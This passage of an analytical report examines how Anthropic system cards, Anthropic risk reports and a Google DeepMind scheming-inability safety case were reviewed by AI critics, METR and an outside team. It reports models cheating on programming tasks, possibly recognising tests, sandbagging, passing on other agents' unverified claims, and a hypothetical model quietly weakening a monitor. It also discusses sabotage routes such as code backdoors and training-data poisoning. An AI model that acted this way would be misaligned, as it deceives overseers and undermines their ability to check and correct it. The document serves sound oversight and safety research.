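| Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Time pressure, open questions about evaluation awareness, thinner evidence from internal use | Broadly agreed |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Mythos Preview | No test for training-gaming, unconnected evidence on early stopping, one claim to confirm | Agreed that better measurements of training-gaming would be ideal |
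| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Mythos Preview | Some development problems, sensitive details and reasons for decisions left out | Called the review reasonable but slightly too warm |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Mythos 5 | No discussion of work with other agents, understated overconfidence, inconsistencies | Planned new tests, and the review mentions revisions |

In its review for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos Preview mistakenly wrote about "my alignment properties", although the draft was about Mythos 5 and the prompt had said so. Anthropic pointed this out beneath the review. Mythos Preview also wrote that Anthropic had expected some of the model's regressions because of decisions to improve it in other ways. The review doesn't identify the regressions or the decisions, so readers can do little with the warning.

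The Opus 5 review is more specific. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 compared the draft with incident-tracking channels, pilot test results and monitoring records. It found that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when directing other agents, although early measurements suggested that the model can pass their claims on to users without verifying them. Mythos 5 recommended that Anthropic acknowledge its limited testing of such settings. It also found that the draft understated how often Opus 5 makes confident claims and later retracts them, compared with Anthropic's own measurements. It reported other inconsistencies between the summary and the sections beneath it, and in how the draft referred to different versions of the model.

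Of the reviews for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5, this is the only one that mentions changes to the draft. It ends, "We made revisions in response to this review." However, Anthropic presents that sentence as part of the report Mythos 5 suggested, and Mythos 5 could not have known when writing the report what Anthropic would do in response. Either Mythos 5 wrote the sentence in anticipation or somebody added it later. Anthropic published the sentence, so it presumably stands behind it, but it does not list the revisions.

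The published section on pilot use is more direct than the critic's complaint suggests. Its list of themes from internal users begins with overconfident and unsupported claims, sometimes based on data the model had invented. But the complaint was about measured rates, and the list contains no figures. Anthropic also introduces the list by saying that alignment issues were not a major theme. It left the analysis of work with other agents, and better measures of overconfidence, for future cards.

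In all three reviews, the critic concluded that the draft was honest and disclosed the concerns that mattered most inside the company. That may well be true, but Anthropic does not describe any trial in which the critic received a draft with a known omission, so outsiders cannot estimate how often it would catch one. Staff could run such a trial by deleting every mention of one serious concern from a copy of the draft, leaving the Slack messages unchanged, and seeing whether the critic notices. They would need to repeat this with several concerns, including some mentioned only once or twice in the messages, because the most discussed concerns would be the easiest to find.

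## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has also let an outside organisation check its safety arguments against private material. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published three reviews of reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose very little risk of catastrophe. METR accepted the main conclusion each time, but in the third review it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

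### How a review works

Anthropic writes the risk report, and METR looks for faults in its argument. METR reads the text before Anthropic removes confidential passages, and a small METR team can question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR then publishes where it agrees and disagrees.

For each important claim, METR considers whether Anthropic has explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR believes it. The last two answers can differ. For example, an auditor who has tested a company's deletion log may be sure the log works but still find the company's screenshot worthless as proof.

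METR also grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim but does not change the conclusion, while a critical issue would probably change it. METR raises no critical issues in its published reviews.

People are responsible for both the reports and the reviews. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names four human authors for the first report and two for an internal review of it. METR does not mention using AI to write its reviews, but AI models produced some of the evidence, for example by grading tests of other models.

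METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by the first report's lead author. But it depends on Anthropic for access, and it signed a non-disclosure agreement that lets Anthropic check each review before publication. For the 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also veto publication. It did not, and outsiders would probably have noticed a veto because METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive details but not block a review.

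### October 2025: an answer that changed under questioning

In its first report, Anthropic (2025) argues that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 committing sabotage, meaning acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covers nine ways this might happen, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of future models. It relies on three general claims: that Opus 4 is unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during such tasks, and that it is unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

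METR began its official review on 20 August and published it on 28 October, alongside Anthropic's report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR first sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and explain why.

One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing down bad intentions. Such a penalty would make the model's written reasoning less reliable evidence of its motives.

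Anthropic replied that any such pressure during training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes Anthropic's admission that "internal miscommunications" about this became clear only in response to METR's questions. Anthropic also says that working with METR sped up some changes in its practices. It moved away from this kind of training in its next models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

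This is probably METR's most useful finding in the three reviews. A critic who only compared the draft with internal messages could easily have missed it, because the people who answered the checklist seem to have believed their first answer.

METR also wanted to ask the same questions of employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic openly called for volunteers, but METR was able to interview only one before publication. That employee's answers did not substantially conflict with the checklist. One interview is very little evidence about a large company, and an employee with something damaging to report may be less likely to volunteer.

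Three significant issues remained in the published review. METR thought Opus 4 might have misaligned motives without ever putting them into words, especially given what Anthropic had learned about the training. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 had not recognised its alignment tests as tests. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it rated the complexity of the actions the model would need to take to sabotage safety research or poison training data.

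Some of the minor issues are examples of undercutting defeaters. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks. METR replied that this is very weak evidence, since a model that falls for jailbreaks may still be a capable programmer.

Anthropic had also cited trials in which auditors found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Those flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so METR concluded that the trials provided little evidence about whether auditors would catch subtle or rare ones. The same caution applies to any critic whose recall has been measured only on obvious planted faults.

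METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied partly on experience with earlier models and on the limited abilities of Opus 4, which made METR's doubts less worrying.

### The internal review

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the same report. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team, explains in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that the company's safety policy requires internal review. He and Daniel Ziegler wrote the team's review. According to the report's lead author, the team had all the information the authors had, checked the facts, and analyzed many of the results itself. Like METR, the team disagreed with parts of the argument but agreed with the conclusion.

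The main known difference between the reviews is that METR's questions revealed the miscommunication about training. The internal team had not found it, though it had at least as much access as METR. The internal reviewers may have shared their colleagues' mistaken assumption. The risk of shared assumptions is one reason the accountants' code treats a review of a colleague's work as a self-review threat.

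The internal team could reanalyse results that METR had to take on trust. For example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, though it considered the estimate important to its assessment. METR has acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many claims, and that its current methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

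The two reviews were also not independent, because METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own. This saved time and gave METR more to question, but it makes the reviewers' agreement somewhat weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Bowman and colleagues largely accept both reviews, though they do not endorse every concern and think more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

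### March 2026: two versions of one review

Anthropic's next sabotage report was about Claude Opus 4.6. METR received it on 11 February 2026, sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later, and received a revised report on 3 March. METR published a separate review of each version. METR (2026) recommends starting with the review of the February version, since it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

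Anthropic again argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) adds that METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR's main doubt was whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from these tests. METR marked itself "uncertain" on that claim because it expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how that recognition affected the model's behaviour.

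METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught. While measuring the length of tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, it found 19 attempts in which the model cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of attempts. METR warns that its comparisons with Opus 4.5 were not rigorous, partly because it had not checked both models for cheating in the same way. Cheating on a programming task is far less serious than sabotage, but if the tests missed it, they may have missed worse behaviour too.

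The other main weakness was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR examined more closely in May.

Private correspondence with Anthropic resolved some of METR's objections but also raised new ones. Anthropic told METR that one of the report's experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more likely to expect unnoticed errors in the report's other experiments.

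Another exchange concerned Anthropic's use of AI to scan its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns, for incentives to seek power. The scan failed to run on 4% of the environments, so Anthropic had people do a basic check that these were no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. For important reviews like this, METR recommends using several different language models and having people verify their judgements, since a single model may miss something important.

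METR's experience with the 2025 report also helped it notice that the new report omitted a condition. In the 2025 report, Anthropic had stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, because a developer with weaker safeguards might give the model more opportunity for sabotage. A reader who had only the new report would have had to think of this condition unprompted.

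Anthropic's revisions resolved two significant and six minor issues. The February version had argued that dangerous goals would most likely come from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. METR had objected that such goals could also arise at other stages. It had also asked Anthropic to specify more clearly which abilities sabotage would require, ideally in testable terms. METR had mostly agreed that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and in its review of the revised report it fully agreed. It remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide such goals.

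### May 2026: a survey of 16 employees

The third review covers one section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). In that section, the company argues that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models pose a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Such automation could be dangerous if, for example, AI systems sped up the development of more powerful AI systems.

Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research because it cannot easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and it serves as an early proxy for automation in other fields. Anthropic therefore considers the risk from automated research in any field to be low for now.

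The whole argument depends on the first step, but Opus 4.6 was already too capable for most of the tests that might have supported it. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. According to the risk report, none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

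Of the 16 employees, three originally thought it likely that Opus 4.6 would meet the threshold within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

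Anthropic also followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk. Some of the other eleven employees might have misread the question in the opposite direction, but nobody asked them. Correcting only the higher-risk answers tends to lower the apparent risk, even if everyone is honest. METR also worried that employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation. It found no reason to expect that strong pressure had occurred, although it saw only summaries of the follow-ups.

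The available answers were an even bigger problem. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest option employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance, which is not very low, they would all have chosen this option, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommends adding an option such as less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

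METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. If a share q of all suitable employees believed that the model met the threshold, the chance that a random sample of 16 would include none of them is

(1 − q)¹⁶.

For q = 17%, this is about 5%, so even 16 clear negative answers would be compatible with roughly one in six colleagues disagreeing. Surveying more people would narrow that range, but it would not show whether those who answered "unlikely" meant 1% or 49%.

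The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the Anthropic safety level that the answers would help rule in or out, and the survey opened by stating that purpose. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee who was unsure could reasonably take this as the expected answer. METR recommends more neutral wording.

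METR also doubts that employees can judge these matters accurately, however they are asked. Its earlier randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity made it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work. The key question was even harder to answer, because it asked what a model could do with better tools, and some respondents may not have used Opus 4.6 for long. If employees tend to make the same mistake, their agreement adds little evidence, as with language models that share a blind spot.

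Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. METR thought AI research is probably an early proxy for other fields, but said Anthropic needed to argue for this explicitly, for example by comparing AI systems with human experts in each field. METR also pointed out that dangerous acceleration doesn't require full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. A survey about replacing a whole researcher could miss this.

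METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgment largely on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

Months of public experience help in judging a model already in use, but nobody has them when deciding whether to release a new one. The lack of public reports is also weaker evidence about research inside AI companies, which may not disclose how much of it they have automated.

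METR again wrote two versions of its review. The updated version took account of two changes METR expected Anthropic to make: disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's software. Those changes would make the account of the survey more accurate, but they would not make the survey better evidence.

METR's published lists of issues give a rough idea of how much changed between versions:

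| Review | Significant issues, earlier version | Significant issues, later version | Minor issues, earlier version | Minor issues, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| March 2026 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| May 2026 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

These counts don't measure how much safer the models became, because Anthropic could remove an issue by explaining something better or by making a weaker claim. Most of the significant issues in the 2026 reviews remained, probably because new wording could not resolve them. Anthropic would need new experiments to find out whether a model recognises tests, or what it cannot do.

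### Four tests for redactions

Risk reports contain commercial secrets and details that could help somebody misuse a model, so Anthropic removes some passages before publication. Readers then have to wonder whether the missing text would change their minds. METR addresses this with four tests:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the developer removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons the developer gives in public.
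- **Balance:** whether the developer's legitimate interests outweigh society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing text matters to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found that the redactions in the 2025 report were fairly small, that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and that the reasons given were accurate. The only material redactions concerned the estimates of effective computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. METR thought keeping these details private was appropriate but recommended a public summary. In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared an estimate with METR, so readers at least knew that this evidence existed.

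The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR noted that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic should also have cited operational security as a reason for the public safety redaction. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text had little effect on METR's conclusions.

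These tests cover only text that the developer writes and then redacts. The section on automated research had no redactions for METR to assess, yet it relied heavily on private evidence, including the survey and internal monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A developer could therefore pass all four tests with a report that never mentions the most important evidence.

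### Critique and independent assessment

METR distinguishes these reviews from an assessment in which an outsider builds its own case for how dangerous or safe a model is. In a review, the developer chooses the threats, gathers the evidence and writes the argument, and the reviewer responds to what the developer presents. This takes less work, and a specific argument is easier to test than a general impression that a model is safe. But the reviewer may never consider a threat that the developer left out.

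Even a threat that the developer includes may fall outside the review. METR examined the sections on sabotage and automated research but not those on chemical and biological weapons, where it did not claim expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure in August that the filters had been off for contractors' exchanges for eleven months. Readers therefore could not infer from METR's favourable conclusions on sabotage that Anthropic's other safeguards were working.

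METR has also tried the more independent approach of choosing the subject and writing the argument itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, no additional redacted information from the companies was important to its conclusions. But it still needed the companies' cooperation, and it could not independently review its own assessment.

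### Making outside review compulsory

Anthropic invited these reviews, but a company can choose not to ask for one. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not. He recommends that it request one next time. This seems sensible, because outside scrutiny is most valuable when the developer itself reports a higher risk, as Anthropic did in that report.

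Two state measures would rely less on a developer's goodwill. Illinois's SB 315 would require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, and California's AB 1405 would create a registry of AI auditors.

An annual audit would still come too late for many decisions. Anthropic published system cards for three sets of new models between May and July 2026, so an auditor who visited once a year would see most models only after their release. The auditor could partly make up for this by examining how the company decides whether a model is safe to release, including the surveys and tests it relies on.

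An audit requirement would also achieve little if the auditor saw only finished documents or if the company could block an unfavourable report. METR found the mistaken answer about training because it could keep asking questions, and it learned about the missing survey response from private correspondence. A registry could help people find auditors and check their identities, but a listing does not show that an auditor did the work, just as the auditors' licences in the Delve dispute do not.

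## An outside team's review of a Google DeepMind safety case

A team that reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case had little more than the published text, whereas METR could question Anthropic's staff and read passages that the public never saw. Google DeepMind released the case in May 2025 as part of a research paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues, and the review followed in April 2026. People wrote both documents, although the reviewers do not say whether they used AI tools.

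### The argument under review

Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. In the safety case, Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it had such aims. The company therefore didn't have to show that the model's aims were good, which would have been much harder.

The argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. Google DeepMind claims that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. It then claims, based on tests, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. If H means that the model could cause severe harm, S that it has enough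 stealth and A that it has enough awareness, the argument is

H requires both S and A.
The model lacks S or lacks A.
Therefore, not H.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The evidence for the second premise comes from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to do something forbidden and then remove the traces.

The first premise rests partly on a comparison with employees. Google DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage it.

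### Six people and four person-months

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Most of the paper's authors belonged to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, which Ulster University describes as a 12-week programme for developing participants' knowledge and skills. The team had experience of safety engineering, machine learning and AI testing, but some members had never worked on a safety case.

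Barrett and colleagues had little contact with Google DeepMind. Phuong clarified the main claim before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They don't report what the company said, and it does not seem to have published a reply.

The review took four person-months and consisted of one round of criticism, with no answers from the developer and no follow-up review. Google DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for four months and apply to the model's immediate successors. A three-month review would have taken most of that time even if it had started the day the case was published. This review appeared eleven months after the case, when Google had already moved on to Gemini 3 Pro.

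### From the wording to the paths to harm

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. Its goal is a case with no remaining credible doubts that could change the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, helped create the method, so the team's favourable view of it is not an independent assessment.

Each member of the team first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid being swayed by the others. The team then examined the scope of the claim and found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper, the laboratory had left it to society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers needed a threshold to continue, so they drew on a New York law and a British government risk scale. They counted an incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

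Google DeepMind also left the scope of the deployment unclear. It wrote that the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within the laboratory or by all of Google's about 185,000 employees. A model that helps maintain Android or Google Cloud has far more opportunity to cause harm than one that a few researchers use.

The main claim varied across the safety case. In the diagram of the argument, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the abstract, it was "almost certainly incapable" of causing such harm, and much of the text considered only harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had deliberately chosen the broad version, which covered all severe harm, because it expected oversight to prevent such harm whether or not the model schemed.

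Next, the team modeled the whole system as eleven components, including the language model, its instructions, memory, tools and monitors, and the people who supervise it. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind's tests examine only the language model, but the other components can supply what it lacks. For example, if an employee pastes a description of the company's network into the instructions, the language model gains some situational awareness without having to work anything out.

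The team then traced paths from this system to severe harm. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent access to live systems. The agent changes a setting, the automated checks pass, a colleague approves the change, and Google Cloud fails for customers such as airlines and hospitals. The agent needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause this outage. Because it isn't scheming, the example counts against the broad claim but not the narrower one.

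A second path is a better challenge to the narrow claim. A scheming model slightly weakens a monitoring program during ordinary coding work, and a later model exploits the gap. The reviewers argue that the first model generally wouldn't need much stealth, because people cannot reliably check so much AI-written code. That is plausible, but the review gives no figures for how much of this code Google's staff check or how many faults they miss.

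The last step before examining the argument was to decide how rigorous it had to be. Engineers base this on how bad the harm could be, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and how well people could control it. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the case had to meet a standard like those for the most dangerous failures in cars and aircraft. That rating would be easier to dispute if only a small, closely supervised group used the model.

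### Twenty defeaters, half of them already known

Two team members searched for defeaters by hand. Each took one branch of the argument, questioned every claim in it, and then criticised the other's work. The published list has 20 defeaters, ten of which the reviewers mark as already noted by Google DeepMind. These include the possibilities that a model acts too fast for people to supervise it and that commercial pressure leads a developer to weaken its oversight.

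Barrett and colleagues credit Google DeepMind for this openness and praise the argument's clear structure, the thoughtful tests and the decision to publish those tests. They criticize the laboratory for leaving the ten known defeaters unresolved and not explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

One recommendation is to show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, rather than at least one of them. Lacking one is enough if harm requires both, but a stealthy model may not need situational awareness of its own if an employee supplies the missing information. A test showing that it has none would then be weak evidence that it is safe. Showing that the model lacks both would protect the argument against this mistake, but not against the coding agent that can cause harm without either.

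The reviewers also checked the evidence behind the first premise. The diagram labels the evidence for the claim about human oversight as "threat modelling and examples", but they found no formal threat modelling or worked examples for it. The paper does describe three threats (sabotage of code, of research and of decisions), but this covers what a model might do, not why people under ordinary oversight could not do it. The only remaining evidence was the short comparison with employees, which also assumes that a developer will watch AI agents at least as closely as its staff, and that agents resemble people enough for the same oversight to work.

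The support for the situational awareness threshold was labelled "expert consensus" and cited two works. One supports the idea that deliberate scheming needs some awareness but sets no minimum. The other also discusses failures that need no awareness, and Google DeepMind did not mention those failures. Both sources are real and relevant, but they don't establish the threshold that the argument relies on.

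### Do CrowdStrike and Knight Capital defeat the premise?

The diagram includes the claim that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", so the reviewers looked for cases where people had. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

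Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it does not qualify. The CrowdStrike outage almost certainly does, and one example is enough to refute the premise as written. Barrett and colleagues put the outage's damage at $2 billion or more in Britain alone, although the headline of the article they cite gives a maximum, "up to £2.3bn".

If Google DeepMind's claim covers all severe harm, accidents defeat the argument because they contradict its premise. If the claim covers only scheming, the argument needs a narrower premise, that ordinary oversight stops people who intend harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it. Accidents don't refute that premise, because no one intends the harm.

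CrowdStrike still weakens the narrower premise, because a saboteur could submit a similar update and pass it off as a mistake. But the saboteur would have to know which fault would get through, whereas an accident needs only one bad change among a great many harmless ones. An AI agent could make up for this by trying often. If each harmful change has a chance p of passing review, the chance that at least one of n changes passes is

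1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that earlier failures don't make anyone suspicious. A person who kept submitting dangerous code would probably lose their job, while colleagues might dismiss an agent's failures as ordinary bugs. Google DeepMind had itself listed the agent's greater number of opportunities as a defeater.

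The reviewers mention a better example only in an appendix, without details. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, concealed unauthorised positions. His actions were deliberate and covert, and the loss was well above $1 billion. Without a definition of top human-level stealth, Google DeepMind could reply that Kerviel must have had it to hide so much. It could say the same of every successful saboteur, so no example could count against the premise.

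### Weighing the tests

Two reviewers tried to weigh the test results formally, using confirmation theory. The question is how much more likely a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

strength of evidence = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false).

An invented example shows why the number of distinct tests matters. Suppose a model without situational awareness always fails a test, while an aware model fails half the time for other reasons, such as clumsy use of tools. Failing eleven independent tests would then be 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as likely for the unaware model. But the reviewers found that nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one task, in which the model must notice that it needs to change a configuration file. They counted only about three distinct tests. Failing three would be 2³, or 8, times as likely for the unaware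 model.

Barrett and colleagues decided against publishing probabilities for Gemini because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right abilities. They used verbal grades instead. They found moderate support for the claim that the model performs poorly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the same abilities in real use.

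The two reviewers said that the exercise had forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". They suggested trying it only if time permits. The finding that nine of the tests were similar damages the safety case even without a theory of confirmation, so a team with less time could read the tests closely and group those that measure the same thing.

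The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to the claim. In another, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. The reviewers are inconsistent about this result. In one appendix they count it as weak evidence against Google DeepMind, and in another they treat it as little evidence about stealth, because persuasion is a different skill.

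### Counter-cases

A developer can answer a list of defeaters one at a time, so the team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that harm will occur.

The first concerns the tests. Google DeepMind could add more tests to address the complaint that they are too narrow, but a model that recognised the new ones could fail them on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers fault the laboratory for not proving that this had not happened. Their doubt is fair, since a model with hidden awareness is the kind that could sandbag, but probably no developer could provide such proof at present.

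The reviewers also argue that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which testing alone can't establish. If n independent trials produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion trials without a failure. The reviewers don't say whether they mean failures per hour, per task or per deployment, which makes the target hard to apply.

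The second counter-case concerns human oversight. Google DeepMind did not explain who reviews the model's work, how quickly reviewers can intervene or who can shut the model down. If models also help write the monitoring software, oversight partly depends on the systems it is supposed to control.

The third objection is that testing a product isn't enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. Good results for one version do not show that Google will control later changes, protect its tests from tampering or keep its safeguards under commercial pressure. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the same objection to AI safety cases in general. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because the planes don't crash in tests. Barrett and colleagues accept that the gaps they found reflect the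 state of the field, not just Google DeepMind.

### What the public material could not settle

The reviewers never learned whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release. Google cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* that the reviewers consulted describes its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and "for illustration only". Barrett and colleagues judged the case as if a release depended on it, and by that standard its gaps are serious. Missing records of the company's safety procedures would matter much less if the paper was mainly a proposal for new tests.

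Google's later documents only partly address this. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the tests as an additional way to assess misalignment risk but gives no explicit criteria for accepting that risk. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, although the report's text mentions five stealth tests.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated six days before the reviewers' manuscript, adds a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches this threshold can still be acceptable if Google judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Making that judgment would raise the question of the model's aims, which the 2025 case had avoided. Google doesn't link the change to the review.

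Outsiders also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had a list of hazards, an analysis of remaining risks or records of how well its monitors work. Barrett and colleagues think that if they had been in closer contact with the developer, they might have rejected the case early and asked for this material before continuing. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing material that Google DeepMind may already have had.

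The reviewers objected that extra tools and memory might change the results of Google DeepMind's tests. They could have settled this question without private access because the tests were published, but they describe no attempt to run them themselves.

### Which steps a model could do

Barrett and colleagues did not compare their work with a language model's, so this division of the work is an inference from what each step required:

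| Step | What a current model could probably do | What needed domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | List undefined terms and compare the versions of the main claim | Choose a defensible threshold for severe harm |
| Model of the system | Draft a list of components | Know how companies really supply and supervise such systems |
| Paths to harm | Suggest many scenarios | Judge which ones are plausible |
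| Defeaters | Compare each claim with the sources cited for it | Decide which doubts could change the conclusion |
| Weighing the tests | Group tests that measure the same ability | Judge whether the results carry over to real use |

Counter-cases are harder to classify. A model could write one quickly, but somebody has to judge whether it threatens the argument or only repeats doubts that apply to every system. Automated searches for defeaters have had a similar weakness, as some of their suggestions were far-fetched or didn't address the reasoning.

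The team's experience supports the need for expert reviewers. Members with more experience in AI, AI testing and safety assurance clearly tended to notice more problems on first reading. The team's pooled first impressions already contained many of the points it developed over the next six weeks of structured review. A review requiring less effort might therefore have several specialists read the case separately and combine their notes, though it would produce fewer worked-out arguments for the developer to answer.

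A model could also check the reviewers' work. The numbering in their list of defeaters skips two numbers, and one passage wrongly says Google DeepMind required top human-level situational awareness, when its claim was about basic awareness. Neither mistake affects the main findings. More importantly, the team found at the end that it had not fully developed several significant doubts from its first reading, including whether the case was really about what Google DeepMind's model cannot do or about how well people control it. A model that kept track of every doubt could have reminded the reviewers of this one while they still had time to pursue it.
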